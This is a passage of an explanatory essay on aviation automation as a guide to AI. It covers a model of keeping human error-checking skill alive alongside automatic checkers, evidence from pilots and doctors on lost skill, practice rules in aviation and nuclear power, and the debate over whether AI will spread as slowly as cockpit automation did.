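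### Keeping people able to check the machine

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026), by an economist and an AI-safety researcher, makes the most detailed use of pilots' experience. It models an organisation that uses an automatic checker to find errors and decides how much practice to pay for so that its staff can find them too. A better checker makes each extra hour of practice less valuable while it is working, so the organisation pays for less practice.

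| | Less informative checker | Most informative checker |
|---|---|---|
| Errors detected while the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| Errors detected when the checker first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |

The better checker adds 12.5 percentage points in normal times and costs 53.5 at the start of a failure. Even if the staff never rebuilt their skill, the organisation would still detect more errors overall unless the checker was out of action for about 19 per cent of the time:

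12.5 ÷ (12.5 + 53.5) = 0.19

Neglecting practice can therefore be sensible for an organisation that cares about average results, but it is a bad choice where a single missed error can kill, as in a cockpit, because staff need time to recover their skill. In another of the paper's examples, training takes four periods to have an effect and skill fades by 10 per cent a period, so the organisation has to begin with 37 per cent more skill than it needs or it will fall short before the training helps.

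Gan and Gan cite pilots and doctors as evidence from outside the model. In a colonoscopy study at several centres, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of procedures before their clinics introduced it and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. Gan and Gan acknowledge that neither profession's record isolates the cause. The doctors' patients or effort might have changed as well as their skill.

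Aviation and nuclear power already have rules that require practice. A US reactor operator has to work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts a quarter, and one who works fewer needs 40 supervised hours before returning to duty. A US airline pilot needs three take-offs and landings in 90 days. That is a low requirement for maintaining manual skill, since the long-haul captains in Haslbeck's simulator test had been landing about three times as often and a quarter of them failed the licence standard. In 2016 the US transport department's inspector general found that the FAA was not well positioned to determine how often pilots flew by hand.

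### Does the slow pace carry over?

Whether AI will spread as slowly as cockpit automation is a separate question from how people should work with it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's large economic effects will take decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products and adopting them, each of which has its own speed limits. The table of intervals fits that distinction well.

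In November 2026 the two returned to the subject with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly but argue that human and organisational change will limit the pace of its effects more than capability will. They do not treat these limits as fixed. AI may find drugs faster, for example, but clinical trials still take years, so they ask how to make the trials faster too. Aviation has a precedent for this. Once regulators accepted fault analysis as proof, they could certify an aircraft as novel as the A320 within a year of its first flight.

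There are several good objections to using aviation as a guide to the pace of AI adoption. Software spreads faster than aircraft. Even jets, which airlines adopted unusually quickly, took two or three years to make up a third of one part of the US fleet. McKinsey could offer a chatbot to 45,000 people without replacing any of its equipment.

Wide use does not guarantee a large effect, though. In a 2025 survey of 3,500 software developers, cited by the Open University Business School, writing code took up about 16 per cent of the working week. An AI that wrote all of it instantly would save a developer only about 16 per cent of their time. But 68 per cent of those using AI reported saving more than ten hours a week, which is more than 16 per cent of a normal week. Either they overestimated the savings or AI was already helping with planning, testing and documents. The second explanation would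 weaken the argument that bottlenecks limit AI's effect, because AI would be speeding up the bottlenecks too.

Most uses of AI also need no certificate. Nobody has to prove that an AI system will make fewer than one serious error in a billion drafted emails, so these uses avoid the longest delay in automatic landing. Some uses do face formal requirements. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively.

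AI systems are also general, whereas each cockpit device did one job. Replacing the radio operator, the navigator and the flight engineer took three separate sets of inventions over about three decades. A pilot who no longer had to hold the wings level could move on to navigation and planning, which the autopilot could not do. When an AI takes over a worker's routine tasks, the same system or its next version may also be able to do the work the worker would have moved on to.

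Writers who compare office workers with pilots therefore usually give too little weight to what happened to the other three jobs. Pilots kept their jobs partly because they were responsible for the whole flight, and partly because regulators wanted a second person to check the first and take over if the first collapsed. Navigators did specialised work that machines came to do better. The growth in pilots' jobs helped flight engineers only if they could become pilots. When Eastern's engineers went on strike in 1962, the airline replaced them with pilots.

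*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that the essay has significant flaws and that AI may be very different from earlier technologies. Its author suspects the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Aviation's history is most useful for fields where, as in aviation, a failure can kill and a regulator has to approve each system. It is much weaker evidence about a technology that improves within months and that people can use without approval.
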